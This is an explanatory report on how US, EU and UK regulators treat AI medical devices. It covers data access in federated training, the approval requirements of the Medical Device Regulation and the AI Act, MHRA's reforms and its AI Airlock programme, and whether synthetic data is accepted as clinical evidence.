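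Developers who use federated training may have trouble giving reviewers patient-level data because they don't hold it. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, FDA's guidance on real-world evidence advises developers without access to identify who has it and consider whether those organisations could give the data directly to FDA. A federation should settle how FDA would get the data in its contracts before training starts.

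According to HLC's *AI as health care*, the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can review independently. A multimodal model that analyses X-rays is unlikely to benefit, because the exemption for such tools in US law does not cover software that analyses medical images.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent organisation called a notified body. EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evaluation into three parts. The manufacturer has to show that the software's output is associated with the condition, that the software calculates the output correctly and reliably, and that the output is clinically useful in the intended patients. A comparison between federated and pooled training mostly helps with the second part.

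The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the instructions must state the device's accuracy. In a federation, each hospital has to document its own data. The text adopted in 2024 applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. Developers need to check whether either change has become law.

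**United Kingdom.** The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI devices under rules from 2002, which include monitoring after release. These rules are likely to change. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) makes 44 recommendations for a new framework, and the government accepted all of them in October, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026). MHRA has also worked directly with developers on difficult cases in a test programme called AI Airlock. Its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven candidates between April 2025 and March 2026.

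### Do regulators accept synthetic data as evidence?

Regulators are more open to using synthetic data for training than for replacing real patients in the final test. FDA's draft doesn't rule out synthetic data, but developers have to explain how they generated it and why it is fit for purpose. IMDRF doubts whether synthetic data can adequately replace human data in validation studies, and recommends labelling synthetic records when they are created so that they aren't later mistaken for real ones. Its draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and it notes that acceptance varies by jurisdiction.

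The EU's AI Act allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. This rule is meant to protect people's data and doesn't make synthetic patients acceptable as clinical evidence.

The most detailed UK discussion is *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), from an expert group convened by MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation. It concludes that evidence for regulators usually shouldn't rest on synthetic data alone. It also says that developers should rely less on synthetic data as the device's risk increases, and may need to collect more data after release to settle remaining doubts. The document covers tables of patient data, not images or free text, and isn't official MHRA guidance.

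Synthetic data can still test things that real data can't. Reich and colleagues suggest using it for rare but dangerous situations of which a hospital may have only a few real cases. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes research on simulated patients and scanners, including a set of artificial mammograms. Such simulations can be built from knowledge of anatomy and physics, which avoids some of the privacy problems of a generator trained on hospital records.

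Reich and colleagues, an expert group, recommend putting fidelity ahead of differential privacy when generating synthetic data for a medical device, and protecting the data by giving only authorised users secure access. This would avoid the accuracy lost to differential privacy's noise, but hospitals could no longer share the data freely, which is the main attraction of synthetic data. A developer who needs permission and a secure environment to use synthetic records might do better to request the real ones on the same terms.
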